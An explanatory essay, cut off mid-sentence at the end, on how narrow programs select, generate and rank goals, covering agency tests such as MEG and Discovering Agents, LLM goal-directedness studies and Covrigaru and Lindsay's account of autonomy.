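# Goal-Directed Decision-Making in Narrow Programs, and Whether Choosing Goals Requires General Intelligence

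## Goals, choice and general intelligence: the terms of the question

Goal-directed programs choose actions by how well each would help bring about a particular outcome, such as a won chess game or a delivered parcel. Engineers have built them since the 1950s. Since the 1970s, some programs have also chosen what to pursue, investigate or learn. People disagree about how far a program can do this without general intelligence, roughly the competence to do most of the mental work that people do. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because "choosing a goal" can mean at least five different things. The example of an imaginary warehouse robot is enough to tell them apart.

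A robot fetches goods from shelves and brings them to a packing table. When a customer orders a kettle, the robot's goal is to get the kettle to the table. A *goal* is what a system directs its behaviour towards, either a state of affairs to reach or a quantity to increase. At the end of an aisle, the robot turns left because that route is shorter. This is *action selection*, which means choosing what to do next with the goal fixed.

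By noon six orders are waiting and the battery is low. The robot has seven goals on its list, six deliveries and recharging the battery, and it can pursue only one at a time. Picking one is *goal selection*. This requires a *ranking rule*, which is a rule or score that a program uses to compare possible goals. For example, a programmer can write "Charge if the battery is below 10 per cent, otherwise take the oldest order" in two lines.

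Suppose a carton falls and blocks aisle 7, and nobody had put "aisle 7 is clear" on the robot's list of goals. If the robot detects the carton and adds that goal itself while running, it performs *goal generation*.

On a quiet night, the robot can practise gripping glass bottles or soft bags, and its choice determines what it will be good at next month. Choosing what to learn differs from choosing to clear an aisle because the benefit comes from a change in the robot, not in the warehouse.

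All of this serves the purpose the owner bought the robot for, which is to ship orders. That is its *final goal*, a goal pursued for its own sake and not as a step towards another. If the robot switched from shipping orders to keeping the warehouse quiet, through some process of its own and without an engineer rewriting the program, it would have chosen a final goal, which is the fifth and strongest kind of choice.

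A full battery, by contrast, is a *subgoal* (or instrumental goal) that the robot adopts because it serves another goal. Much practical machine "goal-setting" happens at this level. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, describes the usual division of labour, in which a person supplies the end goal and some constraints and the system finds the steps to reach it. Its example is the driverless taxi, which would be of little use to the public if passengers had to supply those steps themselves.

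Engineers often write a final goal as a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number that the agent tries to make as high as possible on average. Suppose a delivered parcel counts as 1 and a robot stranded in the aisle counts as −50. On a low battery, one more trip has a 90% chance of delivering the parcel and a 10% chance of stranding the robot, so its average value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−50) = −4.1. Going to charge delivers nothing for now and counts as 0, so the robot charges. The order of the goals follows from the utility function, so nobody has to write a separate rule about batteries. A ranking rule differs from a utility function in that it compares goals directly, as the two-line rule above does, without putting a number on any outcome.

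The *goal space* is the set of all goals that a program can represent. If the robot can represent "item *i* is at place *p*" for 5,000 items and 200 places, its goal space holds at least a million goals, though no engineer typed them out. A goal can therefore be new to the robot's list without being new to its goal space, as "Aisle 7 is clear" would be if the robot can represent aisles as clear or blocked. "The night shift gets fair treatment" is outside the space, and more computing power will not add it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), an essay from a Utrecht University project, argues that chess programs' algorithms have no meaning outside the search space that designers defined, so by definition the programs cannot step outside it to win. That is right for a program with a closed goal space, but it leaves open how much choosing can happen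 inside the space and how large a space a designer can build.

### Narrow and general

A *narrow program* is competent only in the domain it was designed or trained for. *General intelligence* is competence across most cognitive tasks that people can do, including unfamiliar ones. Both definitions depend on breadth, which is easy to confuse with skill. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

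Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that set out the "Levels of AGI", gave breadth and skill an axis each. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Their table, somewhat shortened, records how things stood in September 2023:

| Level of performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
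|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | calculator software | people working through a computer service, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none yet |
| 3, expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none yet |
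| 4, exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none yet |
| 5, superhuman: better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structure), AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet |

A general system is rated by its minimum performance across most tasks. To count as "competent", it must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive work, even if it excels at some of it. The warehouse robot is still classed as narrow even if it fetches kettles better than any person.

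The scheme's weak point is its two-column layout. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats generality as a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to Morris and colleagues making generality binary and instead propose five levels, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. The objection seems fair, and it matters here because a claim that some choice "needs general intelligence" may only mean that it needs somewhat more breadth than a warehouse robot has. A rougher test is enough for the clear cases. Goertzel (2023) writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that even a small change in context or required behaviour generally means a person has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system.

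General-purpose models have improved considerably since the table was compiled. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the start of the "AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra's most striking result came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments without written instructions, in which a system has to work out what the goal is. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, and it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, declined to call the model AGI because closed and deterministic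 puzzles do not capture the open-endedness of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The score is also limited evidence on the present question, because a system that finds the goal a puzzle's designer has hidden has not chosen that goal.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried another new model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on open-ended work before its public launch. He told it to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales reps which park and water projects are getting funding. When he asked for original research, it picked a question about company registration fees, found the data and wrote a paper, which ran to 182 pages because the model never cut anything. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged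 AGI*, by the standard of most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. In the terms above, Mollick supplied the goal each time, and the model selected subgoals under it from a very wide range of options.

People mostly accept these results but disagree about the label because they use different standards. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard, and gave GPT-5, then current, a score of 57%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI systems on ten cognitive faculties and comparing their performance with that of a representative sample of adults with a secondary education. Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds that AGI arrived with the first language models, and Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, who thinks a truly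 intelligent system would learn from far less text.

Some definitions of AGI include the choice of goals. One of the earliest, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires "autonomous self-control", and OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems". In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego argued in *Nature* that existing language models are generally intelligent. They granted that the models "do not form independent goals" but argued that "intelligence does not require autonomy". In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report of the article on the philosophy site Daily Nous, Will Conner objected that any generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in response to novel situations.

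Conner may be right that general intelligence includes forming new goals, but this would mean only that every general system forms new goals. A system could still form new goals without being general. To keep the question open, it is better to define general intelligence by breadth and level of performance alone, as Morris and colleagues do. Their definition covers what a system can accomplish, not how, and they put autonomy on a separate scale. The definition overlaps a little with choosing what to learn, because it counts the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite of generality. But a system can be good at learning whatever a teacher sets it without ever choosing what to learn.

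### Two readings of "requires"

The sentence "choosing goals requires general intelligence" can mean that no narrow program can choose goals at all. The physicist David Deutsch holds a view close to this. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that every improvement in chess programs has come from confining the program's attention more tightly to lines that lead to an immutable goal. An AGI, he argues, could learn to win at chess, but it could also decline to play, invent a new game, or decide halfway through to pursue the most interesting continuation instead of the winning one. A "mere AI" cannot have such ideas because its designers have removed the capacity for them, and that removal is why it plays chess so well. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his later remark that human thinking is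 "primarily about choosing motivations".

The claim that choosing goals requires general intelligence implies that no narrow program can choose goals, so one working counterexample refutes it. The program must be narrow, and it must make the same kind of choice that the claim is about. A robot that adds "aisle 7 is clear" to its own list of goals refutes the claim that narrow programs cannot generate goals, but not the claim that they cannot choose final goals. Working programs do select and generate goals, so for those kinds of choice the question can mostly be answered by examining existing programs.

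The same sentence can also mean that no narrow program can choose *well* in an open world, where situations arise that its designers did not foresee. A single example of a program choosing a goal does not refute this claim. Suppose a pipe bursts in the warehouse. The robot detects an obstruction, generates the goal of clearing the aisle, and drives into the water. It has chosen a goal, but a bad one, because nothing in its goal space connects water with electricity. A defender of narrow programs can answer that a designer could add floods to the robot's repertoire, but the critic will then raise another unforeseen case, such as smoke or a lost child.

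Only a comparison, rather than more anecdotes of this sort, can settle the point. One would put narrow and general systems into the same unfamiliar situations, give them the same sensors and wheels, and score the goals they set. The scoring would have to distinguish choosing a poor goal from pursuing a good one badly, and it would need an agreed standard of what a good goal is. Goertzel's remark about reprogramming gives a reason to expect the narrow systems to do worse, though it concerns performance in general rather than goals in particular. One also cannot safely infer a system's choices in unfamiliar situations from its record in familiar ones. In people, one skill often predicts similar skills, but The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that this is not true of AI systems.

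### The regress

Suppose someone builds a chess program of the kind Deutsch rules out, one that decides in mid-game to play for interest. It scores each continuation both for its chances of winning and for how unusual the position would be, and once it is far enough ahead, it follows the unusual line and gives up the win. Deutsch's answer, already in his essay, is that a thinking program must choose its ideas by "methods, criteria, and objectives that are also the program's own". Here the programmer supplied both the measure of interest and the point at which to switch.

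That answer leads to a regress. Whatever chooses a goal uses some rule to do it, so one can ask who chose that rule. If the programmer did, the critic says the goal was really the programmer's. If the program did, it used a further rule, and the critic can ask who chose that. A program is finite and starts from some piece of code, so the chain has to end at a rule the program did not choose. Choosing goals at random does not avoid this, since a lottery is also a rule, and Deutsch himself allows that an AGI could be entirely deterministic.

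People also begin making choices with likes and dislikes they did not choose. So if choosing a goal requires having chosen every rule behind the choice, no narrow program, general program or human being chooses goals, and this requirement cannot distinguish narrow programs from general ones. Anyone who wants to make that distinction has to say where along the chain of rules the difference lies. Deutsch suggests that in a thinking mind, objectives are ideas like any others, which the search for ideas creates and keeps modifying. On this view, the test is whether a rule remains open to revision, whoever first wrote it, and one can look for this in an actual program.

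The regress is not much of a problem for subgoals, because the final goal provides the rule for choosing them. The robot charges its battery because charging lets it ship more orders. But there is no higher goal by which to choose a final goal. A robot that weighs shipping orders against keeping the warehouse quiet needs some standard to compare them, and if that standard is the number of orders shipped, it will choose shipping.

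## When a program counts as having a goal

The warehouse robot's goals were easy to identify because somebody had written them down, but most systems come with no such record. A heater that runs until the room is warm and a boulder that rolls to the valley floor both end in a predictable state, but most people would say that at most one of them has a goal. The question of whether narrow programs can choose goals only arises if they can have them.

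### Feedback, means-ends analysis and look-ahead

A thermostat set to 20°C in a room at 17°C measures a temperature three degrees below its target and switches the heater on. It switches the heater off when the room reaches 20°C, and the cycle starts again when the room cools. Engineers call this process *negative feedback*. The distance from the goal controls the behaviour, and the behaviour acts to reduce that distance.

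*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) uses negative feedback to explain purpose in both animals and machines. Its example is a torpedo that steers by signals from its target. A clock does not count as purposeful, even if it works properly and someone built it for a purpose, because its movement does not tend towards any final condition. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea came out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between a current state and a goal.

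Part of the case for treating animals and machines alike was that they can fail in similar ways. A light-chasing machine with badly damped feedback overshoots, turns back too hard and overshoots further, until it misses the light altogether. When patients with damage to the cerebellum lift a glass of water, the hand also swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition of purposeful behaviour, as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, was vague, but they kept it because they found the concept useful.

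A thermostat has one remedy for one kind of gap. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957, had several remedies and a method for picking among them, *means-ends analysis*. The program compares what it has with what it wants, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation does not fit yet, making it fit becomes a subgoal. The reference page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces the record of a run on a logic problem, in which the program had to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R":

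1. The two halves stand in the wrong order. A rule for swapping them gives "(if not P then Q) and R".
2. The right half now matches, but the left half has "if ... then" where the target has "or". The program considers a rule that works only on expressions of another form. Getting the expression into that form would be no easier than the problem it already has, so it rejects this subgoal.
3. Another rule rewrites "if not P then Q" as "P or Q", which gives "(P or Q) and R".
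4. P and Q stand in the wrong order. The swapping rule gives "(Q or P) and R", the program finds the two expressions identical, and it stops.

The run took 16 numbered goals. Goals 2 to 16 all served goal 1, which came from the user.

A chess program has to look ahead because its opponent is trying to move it further from its goal. Suppose it has two possible moves and looks only as far as the opponent's next reply. After move A, the opponent can reach positions that the program's scoring rule rates at +3 or −1. After move B, the scores are +1 or +0.5. The program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so A is worth −1 and B is worth +0.5, and it plays B. Real programs do this over millions of positions. They need the scoring rule because the search seldom reaches checkmate.

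All three systems select actions to reach a goal that someone else set. The householder turns the dial, the user enters the target expression, and the programmer defines what counts as a win.

### The intentional stance

These descriptions depend on knowing how each system works inside. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that an observer is entitled to speak of a thing's goals when treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires helps to predict its behaviour. He called this strategy the *intentional stance*.

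*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's cases. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that it "wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "start heating if the temperature is below the setting", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the room near the setting". A game-playing computer is much simpler to describe in terms of goals. The paper's example is one component of the Go program AlphaGo, its policy network, which plays well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

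The usual objection is that this lets almost anything have goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C, which could be said to be its goal. One could even say that a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. The same problem arises mathematically, because any behaviour maximises a utility function that gives every outcome zero.

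Dennett's defenders can reply that such descriptions are useless, because attributing goals to a rock lets us predict nothing that physics doesn't already predict. This seems right, but the reply is incomplete without a way to measure usefulness.

### Weighing a goal against a reflex

One way to test whether a program has a goal uses probability. Suppose a program can step left or right along a track. A light is at the left end for four moves and then at the right end for four, and the program steps left four times, then right four times. Two possible descriptions of the program are "seeks the light" and "always goes left". Suppose each allows 10% noise, meaning that on each move the program has a 10% chance of doing the opposite of what the description predicts.

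"Seeks the light" correctly predicts all eight moves, so it gives this record a probability of 0.9^8, or about 0.43. "Always goes left" correctly predicts only the first four, so it gives the record a probability of 0.9^4 × 0.1^4, or about 0.000066. The first four moves are equally likely under both hypotheses, and each of the last four is nine times as likely if the program seeks the light, so the whole record is 9^4 = 6,561 times as likely.

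The probability that it does also depends on the *prior*, meaning how plausible each description was beforehand. A common choice halves the prior for every extra bit needed to write a description down. Suppose "seeks the light" takes 10 more bits, since it has to mention a light. Its prior is then 1,024 times smaller, and the odds in its favour fall to about 6.4 to 1. If it took 13 more bits, "always goes left" would still be slightly more probable. Each further step to the right, with the light still there, multiplies the odds by nine, so more such evidence soon outweighs the prior.

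Even this small case shows two limits. If the light had stayed on the left throughout, both descriptions would have predicted the same eight moves, and only the prior could have separated them. A third description, "step towards whichever sensor is brighter", also fits the record as well as "seeks the light" does, without mentioning a goal. As with the thermostat, more moves of the same kind will not decide between those two.

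Orseau and colleagues built a full test on this principle. It starts by giving equal probability to two families of descriptions: "devices", which are rules that map inputs to outputs, and "agents", each of which pursues some goal more or less rationally. They tried the test on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons as possible goals. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description came out several hundred million times more probable than the agent description. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description was about 940 times more probable. The agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps over a route that needed 36, so the test can count something as an agent even if it is inefficient.

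In the trial most relevant to choosing goals, the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description fitted this movement better when the test included only agents that keep one goal throughout. When the test also included agents that occasionally switch goals, the agent description fitted far better. An observer who assumes that goals stay fixed can therefore mistake a system that changes its goal for one that has none.

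### Changing the world to see what the system does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would follow a different rule of action if its actions had different effects. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. Someone who only watched the rock might credit it with the goal of stopping the water, since its behaviour is ideal for that, so the paper proposes testing for agency by intervening.

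The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. The test is to move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and to let the mouse learn of the change through repeated trials. If the mouse switches to going left, the cheese was guiding its choice.

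The experimenter can use the same method to distinguish a final goal from a subgoal. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese's arrival independent of where the mouse is standing. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, its position was only a subgoal, a means of getting the cheese.

An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say much the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. Training in a different world would have produced different behaviour, but the program does not adapt once training stops.

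The intervention test divides game-playing programs in an unexpected way. If a look-ahead chess program is given a new rule for how bishops move, its search will find different moves without further help. AlphaGo's policy network on its own would need retraining if the rules of Go changed, so it fails the test, even though it is a clear case for the intentional stance. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition from *Discovering Agents* and describes it as functional, meaning it concerns what a system does and not whether it has experiences. The paper also notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people who study human beings do.

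### A number for goal-directedness

Two of the researchers behind *Discovering Agents*, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, later helped to write a critique of it. The method requires the modeller to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the rule that determines where the cheese goes, but it does not define what makes something a mechanism. With the labels, the mouse is an agent. Without them, the same mouse is not. The method also gives only a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, returned to Dennett's idea of predictive usefulness and gave it a formula, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

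MEG(π, U) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the observed behaviour and U is the utility function that it may be serving. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Take every level of success at U that is possible, from the worst to the best. For each level, find the most random behaviour π′ that achieves exactly that much. This gives a set of models of an agent that pursues U with a certain competence and is otherwise unpredictable.
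2. Score each model by how well it predicts what the system does. The term log π′(d | s) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to choice d in situation s.
3. Subtract log(1/n), the score for guessing blindly among n options.
4. Add this up over all the decisions (Σ), average over the system's actual behaviour (E), and keep the score of the best model (max).

If a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time, the best model also goes towards it 80% of the time, and the model's average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Blind guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. The light-seeking program, which made eight such choices without a mistake, scores 8 × 0.69, or about 5.5.

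A system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. It scores lower for an easy goal, because success is then weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. In a small grid with a cliff, the score for ideal play fell from 37.8 to 16.8 when the target grew from one square to three. Less intuitively, a program that always fled the light would score as high as one that always sought it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the light.

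MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through some earlier state, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. They give the example of an agent with aims for next week, which must also have aims for tomorrow. This makes goals easier to detect, because an observer does not have to wait for the distant outcome. But it also means that the measure cannot always show whether a goal is final or only a step towards another. To tell the difference, one needs interventions like the one with the mouse and the ice.

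Each test works only if the person running it has supplied a good deal beforehand:

| Test | What the tester has to supply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | a record of inputs and outputs; a model of the environment; lists of possible goals and possible mechanical rules; a prior | the probability that the system is an agent |
| Kenton and colleagues | a choice of variables, with the mechanisms labelled; the power to change how each one works, in a way the system can learn about | a diagram of which variables are decisions and which are goals |
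| MacDermott and colleagues | a choice of decisions and of possible targets; a utility function or a family of them; the power to try other behaviours in the same environment | a number from zero upwards |

### Relative to what?

In every row of the table, the tester chooses what to look at, and that choice can change the result. Abel and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior decision by the observer. For example, a person holding a stick can count as one system with the stick or without it. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. They call the set of such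 decisions a *reference frame* and conclude that a system can be an agent only relative to one.

The argument is informal, as its proponents acknowledge, and they leave a rigorous definition of a frame to later work. It is also less damaging than it may sound. Kenton and colleagues had already accepted that their results depend on the choice of variables, and *Agents and Devices* is subtitled "A Relative Definition of Agency". Speed is also relative to a frame, but it has a definite value once the frame is fixed. Similarly, whether the thermostat adapts to a reversed heater is a matter of fact within a given frame.

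People who disagree about a machine's goals may have drawn its boundary in different places. A thermostat, for example, adapts only if its designers are counted as part of the system. A critic who says that a chess program's goal is "really the programmer's" is in effect counting the programmer as part of the system.

### Goals and abilities in language models

Watching behaviour runs into another difficulty when a system does badly, since it may lack the ability or may have it and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and measure it as

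GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose random choices build a 15 cm tower, a model's measuring skill is good enough to build one of 19 cm, and the model builds one of 18 cm. Its score is (18 − 15) / (19 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower its skill allows.

The experiments used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues first gave it the measuring job alone, then fed its errors into 10,000 simulated runs of the whole task. Other tasks required two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with a 20% chance that a random action would replace the chosen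 one and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs of each task.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but still left it well short of full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score partly reflects the model and not just the task.

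These models date from spring 2025 or earlier and now lag well behind the best, so the method matters more than the ranking. The method covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be following another goal acquired in training, such as finishing promptly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal activity, which test whether information about the goal can be decoded from that activity before and after the model reasons. In the behavioural tests, the agent handled instrumental goals but was sensitive to irrelevant cues that looked like goals.

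### Planning, scale and generality

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, often require more than these tests do. Richard Ngo's 2020 essay series *AGI safety from first principles* ties goal-directedness to six traits, which Kenton and colleagues list as self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. A literature review by Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman (2021) identifies two related ideas, that goal-directed behaviour should generalise to new circumstances and that it should be far-sighted. If having a goal required all this, narrow programs might be ruled out before we even considered whether they can choose goals. A chess program that looks ahead is a good test case.

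The program plans well. It considers long sequences of moves and judges them by their outcomes, which is what Ngo means by consequentialism. It aims all its moves at a single score, and it plans again when the opponent makes an unexpected move. But planning does not seem necessary for having a goal either, since AlphaGo's policy network plays to win without it.

The chess program does badly on what Ngo calls scale, meaning sensitivity to effects across large distances and long periods, because nothing beyond the 64 squares and the end of the game affects its choices. Yet if a programmer doubles the depth of its search, it plays better chess in pursuit of the same goal. A system with limited scale can still have a goal, although the limit restricts what that goal can lead it to do.

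The program has no self-awareness in Ngo's sense because it does not represent itself as part of the world, so it cannot take into account that someone might unplug it. This difference matters a great deal to people worried about dangerous AI, which helps explain why Ngo's list is so demanding. Kenton and colleagues remark that the systems he has in mind are agentic in a much stronger sense than their definition requires.

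Some newer scales assume other abilities. *Defining AI Agents* describes a test of purpose based partly on American case law about intent. Level 0 is purely reactive behaviour, a system at level 1 can restate its goal but is easily redirected, and one at level 2 keeps its goal over a short horizon. A chess program cannot restate its goal, yet its opponent's moves do not redirect it from trying to win, so the scale was evidently designed for systems that use language.

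The remaining condition is generality. The chess program generalises to positions that nobody has ever played, and it keeps looking for the best line after losing its queen, though it does not generalise to draughts. The light-seeking program generalised much less, turning round when the light moved. In both cases the evidence of a goal came from varied situations in which the program could pursue that goal, and a narrow domain can supply plenty of those. Generalising in this way takes far less than general intelligence. People often complain that a chess program has only one goal, but in doing so they accept that it has a goal.

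## Choosing among goals a program was given

A chess program has a goal, but it never has to choose between that goal and another. *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* (Covrigaru and Lindsay, 1991) argues that this is why people hesitate to call it intelligent. Many people would call a dog or even a worm intelligent but not a chess computer, although no dog can play chess. The paper attributes this judgment to the computer's lack of autonomy, which it says depends on having the right kinds of goals and being able to select among them. Unpredictability can't be the difference, because on the standard scientific view a dog is as much a deterministic mechanism as a computer.

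### Which kinds of goal matter

Covrigaru and Lindsay take their definition of a goal from Allen Newell, one of the creators of the General Problem Solver. A goal is a pair,

G = {s_c, S_f}

where s_c is the system's current state and S_f is a set of final states, any of which would count as success. The current state must not already be a final state. For a warehouse robot that needs to charge, s_c might be "battery at 40%" and S_f every state with the battery above 95%. Two goals are equivalent if they have the same final states, so a robot at 10% can have the same goal as a robot at 40%.

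Some goals do not fit this definition. If a mother asks her son to do the dishes, the goal ends when the sink is empty. If a butler tells a new maid to make sure there are always clean dishes in the cabinets, she can never finish, because every meal dirties more dishes. Covrigaru and Lindsay call the son's goal *achievable* and the maid's *homeostatic*. A system can have a homeostatic goal when it is already in a final state and only has to stay there. They suggest marking some states as borderline, so that the system acts before it leaves the final states, but they admit that this is only a patch.

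They draw five such distinctions and ask whether each one matters to autonomy:

| Distinction | Meaning | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in or acquired | present when the system starts, or added later | no |
| Exogenous or endogenous | formulated outside the system, or created by its own learning, problem-solving or interaction with its surroundings | no |
| Single or multiple | one goal, or several | yes: it needs several |
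| Subgoal or top-level | dependent on a higher goal, or possible to pursue independently | yes: it needs top-level goals |
| Achievable or homeostatic | finished once reached, or in need of constant upkeep | yes: some must be homeostatic |

The first two entries are the most surprising, since people often say that an autonomous being creates its own goals. Covrigaru and Lindsay reply that someone who chooses between watching television and going to the cinema makes an autonomous decision, even if both goals existed beforehand. They accept that programs can add goals to their own lists while running, but hold that a system's initial structure determines all such goals in some way. A system that created goals at random from a preset range would be producing them internally, but few people would call it autonomous for that reason.

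Subgoals don't count because every problem-solving program chooses among them, as the General Problem Solver did in pursuit of its user's one goal.

On this account, choosing goals does not take much intelligence. Covrigaru and Lindsay say that simple organisms are autonomous despite their limited intelligence. They think that intelligence, as people ordinarily understand it, depends on autonomy rather than the other way around, so the chess computer, which is not autonomous, is not intelligent in this sense either.

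### The chess computer and the operating system

The chess computer falls short of autonomy because it has what Covrigaru and Lindsay call a "one-track mind". Giving it cameras, arms and a battery so that it could move its own pieces would make it seem more human, but they suspect that most people would still find it less autonomous than a fish. Their account implies that additional goals would help more. If the machine could also play draughts, had to keep itself charged, and decided which of the three to do next, it would have several top-level goals, one of them homeostatic, without playing chess any better.

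Unix, a family of operating systems, is a harder case for them. They mention it to show that acquiring goals is not enough for autonomy, since Unix acquires one whenever a user starts a program, and most people would agree that it is not autonomous. But Unix also selects among its goals. A computer with one processor can run only one program at any instant, so a part of the operating system called the scheduler picks which program runs next, many times a second. A typical rule favours programs that have had little processor time recently. The programs may be unrelated, so they look like independent top-level goals.

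Unix also does well on most of the ten marks of autonomy that Covrigaru and Lindsay list. It runs for months, while many of its tasks take seconds. It usually survives the crash of a program, responds to some inputs and ignores others, and needs no further programming once it is running. It has homeostatic goals, such as keeping some memory free. It most clearly fails on fluid, adaptive movement, which Covrigaru and Lindsay do not treat as essential.

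They could answer, using their own definition, that the scheduler chooses among programs without representing the programs' goals. It records each program's priority and the time it has used, but it has no description of the final states the program is trying to reach. They could also answer that the goals belong to the users, since they say that whatever a system with no built-in goals pursues is really the goal of whoever gave it the task. That answer is weaker because Unix has built-in goals, and a warehouse robot gets its deliveries from customers in much the same way.

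This answer saves the account, but it lets a modest program meet the main condition. An engineer could write a scheduler that meets it by storing a description of each task's intended result and checking whether the task has achieved it. Covrigaru and Lindsay can accept this, because they treat autonomy as a matter of degree and as a property of how an observer describes a system. Philosophers who follow Kant would say that none of this is autonomy, which for them means deciding one's own principles of action, but the account still holds as an account of goal selection.

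### Priority and urgency

Engineers use the term *arbitration* for settling which of several competing goals controls a machine. The simplest method is a fixed order, like the two-line rule that sends the warehouse robot to charge when its battery is low. The weakness of a fixed order is that a goal at the bottom may never get a turn, however pressing it becomes. A common remedy is to combine a goal's importance, which stays the same, with its urgency, which changes:

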